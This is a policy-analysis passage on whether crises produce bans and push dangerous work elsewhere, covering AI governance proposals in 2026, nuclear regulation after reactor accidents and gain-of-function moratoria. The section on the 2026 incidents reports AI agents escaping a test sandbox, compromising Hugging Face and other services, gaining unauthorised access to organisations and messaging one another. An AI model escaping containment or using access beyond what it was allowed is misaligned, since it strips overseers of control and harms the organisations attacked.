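Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, are more hopeful about what a crisis could achieve. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they think binding international rules are close to impossible in ordinary times, because the United States has no incentive to limit its own industry by treaty and China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. A crisis could change this by leaving less time for decisions and weakening the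 people who normally block them. The paper cites the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to the Basel III banking rules, and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks, after which governments strengthened their cyber authorities.

The paper's examples of successful responses to crises count against the idea that crises naturally end in bans. Basel III, for instance, made banks hold more capital but left them in business. However, these examples are hand-picked. The paper also treats the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a cautionary tale, and acknowledges that crises often produce some kind of governance but "have not reliably produced good governance".

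Wilkinson and colleagues argue that preparation separates the good outcomes from the bad. They want governments to draft treaties in modules that can be signed quickly, with red lines for unacceptable risks already written in. Each government would decide beforehand which conditions trigger emergency powers, and would keep those powers under democratic control. National AI safety institutes, which mostly test models and give advice, would get formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out. Wilkinson and colleagues also call for tools that can shut down or patch a model during an emergency, and for back-channels between governments like the Cold War hotlines.

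A treaty that was ready to sign could limit displacement by binding the countries where the work would otherwise go, whereas a legislature with nothing prepared can ban work only within its own borders. Shutdown tools would also give frightened officials a less drastic option on the first day than banning a whole field. The red lines are the weak point because the United States and China would have to agree on them. Diplomats can draft them alone, but the paper's opening chapters explain why the two countries won't agree. A draft written in advance may also address a different disaster from the one that happens.

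### The incidents of 2026

The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 partly test these forecasts. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other public services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration mistake. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the OpenAI incident involved more than 1,000 AI agents, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover it.

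The companies reacted first. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic announced at the end of that month that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that after another incident in September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models until it had better safeguards. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office claimed on 3 September that no company had taken "meaningful steps" to honour earlier promises to pause. That was harsh, but the pauses were voluntary and the companies would decide when to resume.

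California and New York both enacted their frontier AI laws before the agents got out, so neither law is evidence that the incidents changed policy. California had passed SB 53 the year before, and New York had finished the RAISE Act by the spring.

In Washington, the incidents led to calls for narrower laws as well as for a ban. A bipartisan group of ten House members cited escaped agents when it asked the House leadership to speed up pending oversight bills, ExecutiveGov reports. President Trump, by contrast, told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A week later he and six technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord under which companies should have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in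 court.

Part of the proposal for a ban predates the incidents. Sanders had already tried to halt the construction of data centres in March (U.S. Senate, 2026). The summer's incidents gave him more persuasive material, and his office's September announcement quotes messages that the escaped agents sent one another, including "We should obey collective". Few legislators will read a technical report on sandbox failures, but they will remember that line. Kuran and Sunstein think vivid examples of this sort start cascades.

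### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced the bill with Representative Greg Casar on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September with support from several employees of the companies it would restrict, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

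The bill combines a sweeping ban with something like a licence. It permanently bans superintelligence. It also pauses the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then requires federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system. Its effect depends on which systems are banned and which can be approved.

The sponsors changed that boundary within three weeks. In their first summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. When they introduced the bill, the definition covered an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or one capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, Common Dreams reports. A system that equals people at most office work would meet the first definition but might not meet the second.

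Another part of the bill covers much less capable systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile article in a libertarian magazine, describes a list of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The traits include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release attributes both abilities to current models. If so, the permanent ban would cover models that companies already sell, whether or not they meet the bill's definition of superintelligence.

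That reading is probably too strict, because the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after removing them. But it would be difficult to remove a model's ability to speed up AI research without also removing its ability to write good software, and a prosecutor who read the list literally would have broad grounds for bringing charges.

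The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals, and Reason notes that the criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare these with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Such punishments would make it very risky to run a secret project inside an American company. They would also give a company that wanted to continue a strong reason to leave before the law took effect. If courts applied the ban on funding to foreign projects, it could make leaving harder by stopping American investors from paying for the same work abroad.

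The bill would have the government pursue international agreements, but nothing in the sponsors' summary makes the domestic ban conditional on them. The American ban would therefore start immediately, while a Chinese ban would depend on diplomacy.

The same summary doesn't mention military or intelligence work. It has no national-security exemption, as supporters of a strong ban would want, but it doesn't explicitly require the Pentagon to stop either. Its ban on superintelligence applies to any "person or entity", and American courts generally presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government unless the statute shows otherwise. A defence contractor would have trouble escaping such a ban, but a government laboratory might be able to argue that it isn't covered. This ambiguity would be a serious gap because a military project could absorb so much displaced work.

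Few people expect the bill to pass as written. The Los Angeles Times gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, called a ban "a profound mistake" because it would mean giving up lower costs and medical advances. The sponsors were still campaigning for the bill on 1 December, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). By then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed his own law to slow development. Safety experts criticised his proposal for still allowing dangerous progress.

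Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January, and Casar is already planning for the next term. In November he suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and thought some Republicans might support it. He had publicly called for such a ban a day after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A narrower bill would be easier to pass, but its effects might be just as broad, because the leading companies now use automated research in building every new model.

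### A pause with conditions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, opposed the bill on the day of its announcement in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), even though he wants a federal AI agency and thinks that a pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary. He calls a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thinks the sponsors underestimate how hard it is to measure AI abilities, a difficulty that would let authoritarian governments game the rules, and neglect the harms AI does now.

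Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" addresses a small part of this criticism. The ban is still permanent and starts domestically, so his main objection stands. His confidence that the United States would fall behind is harder to justify, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that an American halt might slow them too.

As an alternative, Marcus quotes a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The proposal would let developers continue to build narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They could build stronger systems only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had enough alignment, control and oversight. Development could then resume without Congress repealing anything. Marcus likes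 this because it would give companies a reason to do safety research that could help them meet the standard.

Aguirre's proposal would also give companies a reason to stay. A company may keep its team at home if it expects permission in three years, but it has no reason to wait out a permanent ban. However, there may be no known way to show high assurance for a very capable system. Aguirre's condition would then work as a ban, and companies that realized this would treat it as one. The proposal also needs an authority with the skill and staff to judge the evidence, and Europe's AI Office is already stretched.

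Aguirre's wording has a further problem if only one country adopts it, because "the current frontier" changes over time. If foreign laboratories kept advancing, a domestic developer could argue that a system banned last year was now well below the frontier and therefore legal. The rule would then let American companies keep advancing as long as they stayed behind the leaders, which may be a sensible compromise but is not really a pause. The Sanders and Casar bill avoids this problem, though its temporary pause on advanced AI resembles Aguirre's condition. The two proposals differ most over whether anyone could ever earn permission to build superintelligence.

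Polls suggest that a conditional rule has wide public support. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% of American adults said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. The 64% includes people who would accept the technology after proof of safety, so it overstates support for a permanent ban. A 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute asked more directly, and 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Both sponsors favour restrictions, and both polls came before the summer of 2026. Large majorities had apparently supported restrictions for years without a law being passed, which suggests that legislators lacked urgency rather than public support.

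### Why 2026 is a weak test

The summer incidents had some of the features that Birkland looks for. They were sudden and unusual, and they suggested that worse could follow. But the victims were a handful of organisations, nobody reported mass casualties, and the public learned of the incidents from company disclosures after the danger had passed. It was also fairly clear who was to blame, so the argument that blame alone would bring a near shutdown looks weaker, although that argument was about a disaster with millions of deaths.

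Five months is also too short to judge what Congress will do. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months after the widely televised Exxon Valdez spill, and the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform, nearly two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed. If Congress bans self-improving AI in 2027, historians may well trace the ban to the Hugging Face break-in.

A deadlier event would probably make a ban more likely, but the kind of disaster also matters. If a company's system escaped and killed thousands of people, the public would be angry at that company and others like it. If a hostile state used AI to attack a power grid, many voters would want their own government to have better AI, and a president could present a ban as surrender. Chatham House includes both malicious use and malfunction in its list of possible crises, and the two could push policy in opposite directions.

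Counting votes in Congress may also lead people to underestimate the danger of a hasty ban. Legislators need months to agree, and they spend some of that time in hearings where someone can ask about displacement. An executive agency with the right powers can move much faster. About five weeks after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Interior Department stopped drilling, using laws that Congress had passed decades earlier.

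## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

After reactor accidents, some governments kept their reactors running under stricter rules, while others shut them down temporarily or permanently. People who want strong rules for AI can cite the fall in breakdowns at American reactors after 1979, and those who fear AI bans can cite the coal that Germany burned after it closed reactors. But these results came from different policies, and neither shows whether nuclear work moved to less accountable actors.

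### Stricter rules for reactors that kept running

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators' response made the accident worse. Some radioactive gas escaped, but not enough to give local residents a detectable dose above natural background levels, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

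After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, issued no full-power licences for new plants until August 1980. In the meantime it wrote an action plan that focused on operator error. *Learning by accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) describes how the plan called for redesigned control rooms and more training. The NRC also inspected plants more often and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events. In the late 1980s its closer monitoring led to shutdowns lasting several years at plants it considered unsafe.

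The electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. By the end of 1980, every American utility that ran or was building a reactor had joined. INPO evaluates plants on site, accredits training programmes and circulates reports of what has gone wrong elsewhere. The industry had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, so the public learns little from them, but inspectors can get a plant's managers to act on a report without publishing it.

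The kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island's operators. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* describes how the NRC and the industry each expanded their efforts to share operating experience after the accident.

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was far worse than the accident at Three Mile Island, and the Soviet government admitted it only after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Governments dealt with the secrecy first, agreeing within five months to a convention that obliges countries to report accidents that could affect other states. They agreed to another on emergency help in the same period. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. Its members review one another's safety reports, but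 it sets no penalties for poor ones. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that engineers also corrected design flaws in the other reactors of Chernobyl's type. According to GZERO Media (2026), countries also installed faster shutdown systems, and the world's nuclear capacity kept rising, though more slowly.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled the back-up generators that powered its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. The following year the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators where floods and earthquakes would not destroy them. The industry also opened depots in Memphis and Phoenix that can send spare equipment to any American plant within about a day. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power,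 with an independent one.

### Did the rules make reactors safer?

The most careful evidence comes from David and colleagues, who studied unplanned outages at US plants after Three Mile Island. In an unplanned outage, a plant stops because equipment fails or an operator makes a mistake. Most of these outages begin with a scram, a rapid shutdown that strains the equipment and so increases the chance of a serious accident.

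The study covered 47 reactors through 5,349 spells of operation between 1976 and 1991. Its model estimates the risk that a running reactor will have an unplanned outage, given how long it has been running. It adjusts for the time since the last refuelling and the length of the previous outage, because a reactor often runs less smoothly after major repairs. The model also gives each plant its own level of risk in each period, so a few very good or bad plants can't hide what happened at the others.

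The average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49% lower in 1986–91 (95% confidence interval 44% to 54%). Twenty-seven plants improved by a statistically significant amount, and none got significantly worse.

The study's weakness is that it has no comparison group, because every American reactor came under the new rules at about the same time. The reactors might have improved anyway as their staff gained experience. But learning usually slows over time, and most of the improvement came after 1985, when the plants were entering their second decade or well into it. That timing fits the reforms better, since simulators and training programmes took years to introduce.

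The riskiest plants also improved the most, which makes sense if regulators concentrated on them. Of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. Some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. David and colleagues respond that regression to the mean should also have made the safest plants worse, but those plants stayed remarkably stable.

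Ageing can't easily explain the fall, because it should have had the opposite effect. Makarin and colleagues estimated that the risk of an accident rises faster and faster as a reactor ages.

Commercial incentives are harder to rule out. A utility has to buy replacement electricity when its reactor stops without warning, and David and colleagues estimate that the outages avoided at the 27 improved plants were worth $48 million a year. Outages were expensive before 1979 too, so this incentive alone doesn't explain the timing, but it may have become stronger after the accident. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment, a real event that lets researchers compare groups under different conditions (here, reactors before and after March 1979). The NRC tightened its safety rules, and state commissions began to let utilities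 pass on less of their operating costs to customers. The average refuelling shutdown grew from eight weeks to more than 14, which gave staff more time for maintenance. Financial pressure may therefore have contributed to the improvement, along with the safety rules.

Outages are also an imperfect measure of danger. Before the accident, the reactor with the lowest risk of an unplanned outage was the other one at Three Mile Island, which had the same valve flaw as the reactor that melted. An AI company with few reported incidents could likewise have a serious weakness that no incident has yet exposed.

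#### Fewer accidents, but not fewer catastrophes

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates the cost of 174 nuclear accidents worldwide and compares the number that cost at least $20 million with the number of reactors in operation. The rate of these accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s onwards, dropped significantly after Chernobyl, and then levelled off at two or three a year for every thousand reactors. With almost 400 reactors running, that is about one accident a year.

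This is weaker evidence for the reforms than the American study. The rate was already falling before Chernobyl, and the analysis does not separate the effects of the new conventions from those of better equipment. Some governments may also have concealed accidents. *How safe is nuclear power*, a 2016 statistical study, found few or no learning effects, depending on which list of accidents it used.

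The largest accidents are the main reason to doubt that nuclear power became safer. Among accidents costing more than $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the most extreme accidents became worse. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of all recorded damage. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the changes after Three Mile Island reduced moderate accidents but not extreme ones. They thought it was too early to judge the reforms after Fukushima. Their paper *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, which uses 216 events, still estimates a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

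The main reason for strong AI rules after a disaster is to prevent a larger one. Nuclear power is good evidence that rules can reduce routine failures, but much weaker evidence that they prevent catastrophes. The comparison with AI is also limited because a utility can't move its reactors to a country with looser rules, whereas an AI company can at least move its researchers.

### What happened when reactors stopped

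#### Germany

Germany had 17 reactors at the time of Fukushima. It shut eight within months and passed a law to close the rest by 2022, although the last three ran until April 2023.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to compare actual electricity production with what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the missing nuclear power. They estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), gives 1,100 excess deaths a year. The published version has a lower cost range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

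The main objection is that hourly data are good for working out which plants took over when a reactor closed, but less useful for judging what Germany would have built over the following decade. The decision to abandon nuclear power may have strengthened support for wind and solar, which would make the extra pollution partly temporary. That might lower the estimate for later years, but it wouldn't change the number of people who had already died.

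#### Japan

Japan's halt was less deliberate. Reactors stopped one after another for routine inspections, and local opposition and new safety reviews kept them from restarting. None ran for almost two years from September 2013. The halt then resembled the conditional pause that Aguirre proposes for AI, because a reactor could restart once it met the new regulator's standards. Fourteen had restarted by 2025.

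*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that electricity prices rose, by different amounts in different regions, when fossil fuels replaced nuclear power in Japan after Fukushima. People used less energy, and more of them died during very cold weather. An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with about 28% of Japan's population.

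That version also concluded that stopping the reactors had killed more people than the accident, a claim that the abstract of the 2021 version omits. A research brief by Neidell and colleagues attributes an estimated 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and a projected 130 eventual deaths to radiation. Deaths from higher prices exceed that combined total within four years only if the estimate for the cities holds for the rest of the country.

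The estimated deaths from the halt shouldn't have been compared with those from the accident anyway, because a halt that began after the accident couldn't have saved anyone from it. Its benefit depends on the future accidents it prevented. The evacuation deaths also resulted from an official response, so the comparison is largely between two reactions to the same disaster. The estimate of cold-weather deaths doesn't depend on this comparison, but prices may not explain all of the fall in use, because the government was also urging people to save electricity. A different policy, such as subsidising heating for the old and the poor, could also have prevented some of these deaths while the reactors stayed shut.

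#### Countries after Chernobyl

In a preliminary paper, Makarin and colleagues try to estimate how many reactors the world failed to build because of Chernobyl. They compare 34 countries that have had nuclear plants, before and after 1986. In their simplest estimate, yearly growth in the number of reactors fell by about 0.3 per country. It fell by about 0.7 in democracies and hardly at all elsewhere, although other versions of the model also find a smaller decline outside the democracies.

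They then used satellite measurements to estimate how much a new nuclear plant reduces air pollution in the nearest city, and converted the result into about 816,000 life-years saved per plant. They multiplied this by 389 missing reactors to get 318 million life-years lost, but warn readers not to take that number literally.

This is good advice, because the calculation assumes that growth would otherwise have continued at its earlier pace for 38 years. But in 1978, before any of the three accidents, American utilities placed their last reactor order for decades. Reactors take years to build, so a shortfall in 1987 often reflects decisions made in the 1970s. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) likewise treats the accident as only one of several reasons for the industry's trouble. The calculation also mixes units by multiplying the estimated benefit of a whole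 plant, which may contain several reactors, by 389 individual reactors.

The paper is more convincing about who pushed for the slowdown. After Chernobyl, American politicians who received more money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power. British members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches, while those sponsored by other unions did not. This does not prove that lobbying stopped any particular reactor. But companies that sell a substitute have an interest in a ban, and a disaster gives them a respectable reason to ask for one.

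### Substitution is not displacement

The German and Japanese studies mostly measure a switch from nuclear power to fossil fuels. Because fossil fuels could replace the reactors, nobody had to run one in secret or in another country.

Italy is a closer example of displacement. It closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987 and has since imported a lot of electricity from France, which gets most of its power from nuclear plants. French inspectors, whose oversight is not lax, therefore regulate some of the reactors that supply Italy.

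The break-even formula covered displacement alone. A substitute adds its own harm, *S*:

change in risk = *cAh*(*dk* − 1) + *S*

Wheatley and colleagues expect the world's reactors to cause about $1.5 billion of accident damage a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if one can cost ten times as much. Germany had closed ten reactors by the end of 2017. At the higher figure, ten average reactors would account for roughly $0.14 billion a year.

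The table combines that amount with the lowest published estimate of the cost of the German phase-out, and treats dollars and euros as equal. The displacement is an invented example in which half of the closed reactors are replaced by reactors abroad that are twice as dangerous, so *dk* is 1.

| What follows the closures | Change in accident damage ($bn a year) | Harm from substitutes ($bn a year) | Total change ($bn a year) |
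|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces the reactors | −0.14 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Fossil fuels replace them | −0.14 | +3 | +2.86 |
| Half of them reappear abroad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fossil fuels replace them and half also reappear abroad | 0 | +3 | +3 |

In this example, displacement cancels the whole safety benefit but hardly affects the total, because ordinary air pollution does so much more harm than the expected accidents. The model's average damage is infinite unless there is a limit to how bad an accident can get. But even if the worst accident cost a hundred times as much as Fukushima, extending the same pattern gives expected accident damage of only about half a billion dollars a year for ten reactors.

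For frontier AI the proportions could be reversed. Supporters of a ban think the work itself is enormously dangerous, while the substitutes, such as getting more out of existing models, might do much less harm. In that case *S* would be small and the effect of a ban would depend almost entirely on *dk*. The German study does not measure *dk*, so German coal should not be cited as evidence that banned AI work would go underground.

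### The shift to Russian and Chinese reactors

The market for new reactors is a better place to look for displacement. In *The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy* (2025), the International Energy Agency, which advises mostly wealthy governments on energy, counted 52 reactors that had started construction since 2017. Of these, 25 had Chinese designs, 23 had Russian designs and four had designs from other countries. The agency had found a similar pattern in 2022, when 27 of the 31 reactors it counted had Chinese or Russian designs.

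Most of the evidence suggests that the new reactors in states with less open governments were built for reasons other than Western bans. These figures therefore probably don't show displacement, although they resemble what critics of bans fear, which is that Western countries retreat after accidents and less open states take over.

#### Bans, costs and loans

The Chinese reactors are the weakest evidence of displacement. China has built almost all of them at home, for its own customers, and would have needed the electricity whatever Germany did. Economic growth is a common reason to build reactors. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) reports that Fuhrmann (2012) found a significant positive link between economic development and reactor construction.

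Most of the Russian reactors are outside Russia, in countries such as Turkey, Egypt, Bangladesh and India. These countries could in principle have bought from Western companies. Export bans don't explain why they didn't, because the United States, France, Japan and South Korea never banned reactor exports after an accident. The United States didn't ban new reactors at home either. In February 2012, less than a year after Fukushima, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two in the state of Georgia.

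Makarin and colleagues report that the estimated cost of the reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and it later passed $30 billion. They estimate that recent Chinese reactors cost about $2 billion each and took four to six years to build. Westinghouse, the American company that designed the Georgia reactors, filed for bankruptcy in 2017. A Japanese-led group gave up its plan to build reactors in Turkey because the expected cost had risen so much.

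High costs are partly linked to the accidents, however. Makarin and colleagues describe regulators adding requirements while a plant is under construction, and critics blame such changes for much of the cost overruns. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that American states with stronger environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. The paper calls this suggestive evidence that local opposition raises costs. Rules that make existing reactors safer can therefore make new ones too expensive to build, and a country may lose its nuclear industry without banning it.

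Russia also offers loans that private companies can't match. It agreed to lend Egypt $25 billion, about 85% of the cost of Egypt's four reactors, and to lend Bangladesh around 90% of the cost of its two. In Turkey, Russia's state nuclear company owns the plant and will recover its money by selling the electricity. Western governments had partly limited their own ability to compete on financing. The US government's development bank refused to finance nuclear projects until 2020, and the World Bank refused until 2025. These bans probably helped Russia win some of its customers, but they applied to lending and not to the development of reactors.

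In India, a law that made nuclear suppliers more accountable favoured a state-backed one. The law, passed in 2010, allowed the operator of a nuclear plant to seek compensation from its suppliers after an accident. American companies stayed away for years because they feared the liability, while Russia kept building reactors there. AI liability rules could have a similar effect if they drove out private developers but left state-backed ones in the market.

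Only Germany comes close to a direct test, because it was a reactor supplier that turned against nuclear power. Siemens merged its reactor business into a French-led company in 2001, as Germany was preparing its first phase-out law, and left the nuclear industry completely after Fukushima. Much of its expertise went into a Franco-German reactor design that France, Finland, Britain and China have built or are building. If the phase-out displaced German reactor work at all, the work probably went mainly to France, not to the kind of secret or military projects that worry critics of an AI ban.

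Bans were therefore a minor cause of the shift, well behind construction costs, state finance and China's demand for electricity. An AI ban could still displace a lot of work, because the nuclear case doesn't include a leading reactor supplier banning its own industry while foreign customers were still eager to buy, and an American ban on frontier AI would be very similar to that.

#### Are the new reactors overseen less well?

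The country where a reactor stands licenses and inspects it, so the designer's nationality is a poor guide to how well the reactor is supervised. Finland has run two Soviet-designed reactors since around 1980, with Western safety systems and a demanding regulator. British regulators approved a Chinese design in 2022 after a review of about five years. Turkey and Bangladesh, by contrast, are building their first nuclear plants and have regulators with little experience. *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, by Blandford and May, studied how the industry learns from accidents when many developing countries were planning rapid nuclear expansion.

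China's own oversight is harder to judge from outside. In 2021 fuel rods leaked at the Taishan plant in southern China, which became public because the French company involved had asked the American government for permission to help. Chinese officials then said that about five of more than 60,000 rods were damaged and that there was no danger. EDF, the French utility that owns part of the plant, said it would have shut the reactor down if it had been in France. The Chinese operator did so about a week later. The reactor's design was French, so the delay and secrecy had more to do with its location than its design.

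Less openness has not clearly made these reactors more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues estimate that after Chernobyl, the predicted accident risk of reactors in democracies rose relative to those in other countries, by about a quarter of the sample average. Democracies stopped building and kept old reactors running longer, while some authoritarian states built newer, safer designs. If that is right, the danger ratio *k* for a new Chinese reactor could be below 1, even though outsiders can find out less about it.

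But the estimate depends on accident records that are less complete outside democracies. The prediction also uses only a reactor's age and design generation, so a new plant would get the same good score even if it were never inspected.

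## Moratoria on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research is a closer comparison for AI than nuclear reactors are, because a virologist, unlike a reactor's owner, can change countries or funders and continue much the same work. People who fear displacement can also point to it, since the United States stopped funding certain virus experiments in 2014 and some critics believe the work then moved to a laboratory in Wuhan, China.

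### Why scientists disagree about the research

In its broadest sense, gain-of-function research is any work that genetically changes an organism to give it a new or stronger trait. Much of it is uncontroversial, but work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic is disputed. The dispute began in 2011 with H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo altered the virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a model for humans. The US government funded both projects, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

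The teams wanted to find out which mutations would let the virus spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for them in the wild. It is doubtful whether this knowledge has protected anyone. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked eight experts about this for its report *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven thought the research had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split four to four on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. One supporter credited it with speeding up tests of COVID-19 vaccines. One opponent replied that drug developers respond to threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a mutation made in a laboratory will appear in nature.

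Seven of the eight also accepted that the research can be dangerous, through an accident, a theft or the misuse of published results. Estimates of the danger differ widely. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that his own work would start one less than once in 33 billion years, which is less than one three-millionth of even their lower estimate.

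*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), by the analysts the government hired to settle the question, calls for more basic research on laboratory accidents. Because of this uncertainty, nobody can say how much risk any of these moratoria removed, though the break-even condition is unaffected.

### The researchers stop themselves, 2012–13

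A federal advisory board first recommended that the journals publish the two H5N1 papers without their most sensitive details, then changed its mind in March 2012. In the meantime, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had agreed that for 60 days they would do nothing likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and would not work with the viruses that already spread between ferrets (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). They extended the pause several times, and it lasted a year.

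No government enforced this moratorium. It covered a small field whose leading researchers had all signed, so few people were left to take up the work elsewhere. The risk of displacement was greatest at the end, because the signatories declared in January 2013 that work could restart in countries that had settled their rules. The United States hadn't, so American-funded laboratories had to wait until its health department issued a framework on 21 February, but that four-week delay was too short to give anyone a reason to move the work abroad.

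The framework allowed funding only if a proposal met seven conditions. The most important was that the new virus could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle, under which a laboratory should not invent a pandemic virus that would otherwise never exist.

### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014, leading US government laboratories reported a series of accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax that they believed was dead, contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1, and found vials of smallpox that should have been destroyed decades earlier. None of the accidents involved engineered pandemic viruses, but the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists who opposed creating such viruses, used them to call for a halt to that research, much as Birkland's account of focusing events would predict. A rival group, Scientists for Science, answered that the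 research was safe and essential.

On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The pause covered every federal agency, so researchers could not get around it by applying to a different one. Agency heads could waive it for work "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The government also asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily.

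According to press reports from December 2017, the pause stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later let ten of them resume. Of the remaining eleven, eight were on influenza and three on MERS.

ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, explains that funds for two of the stopped projects went to other research within the same awards. In this most harmless form of substitution, the scientists kept their grants and did safer work until 2019, when NIH released money for the original experiments. An AI company under a moratorium might behave the same way if someone kept paying its staff, but a ban that cuts off its revenue would not provide that money.

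### The review that replaced it

The health department ended its part of the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of work expected to create a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Reviewers outside the funding agency would weigh the risks and benefits and could block funding.

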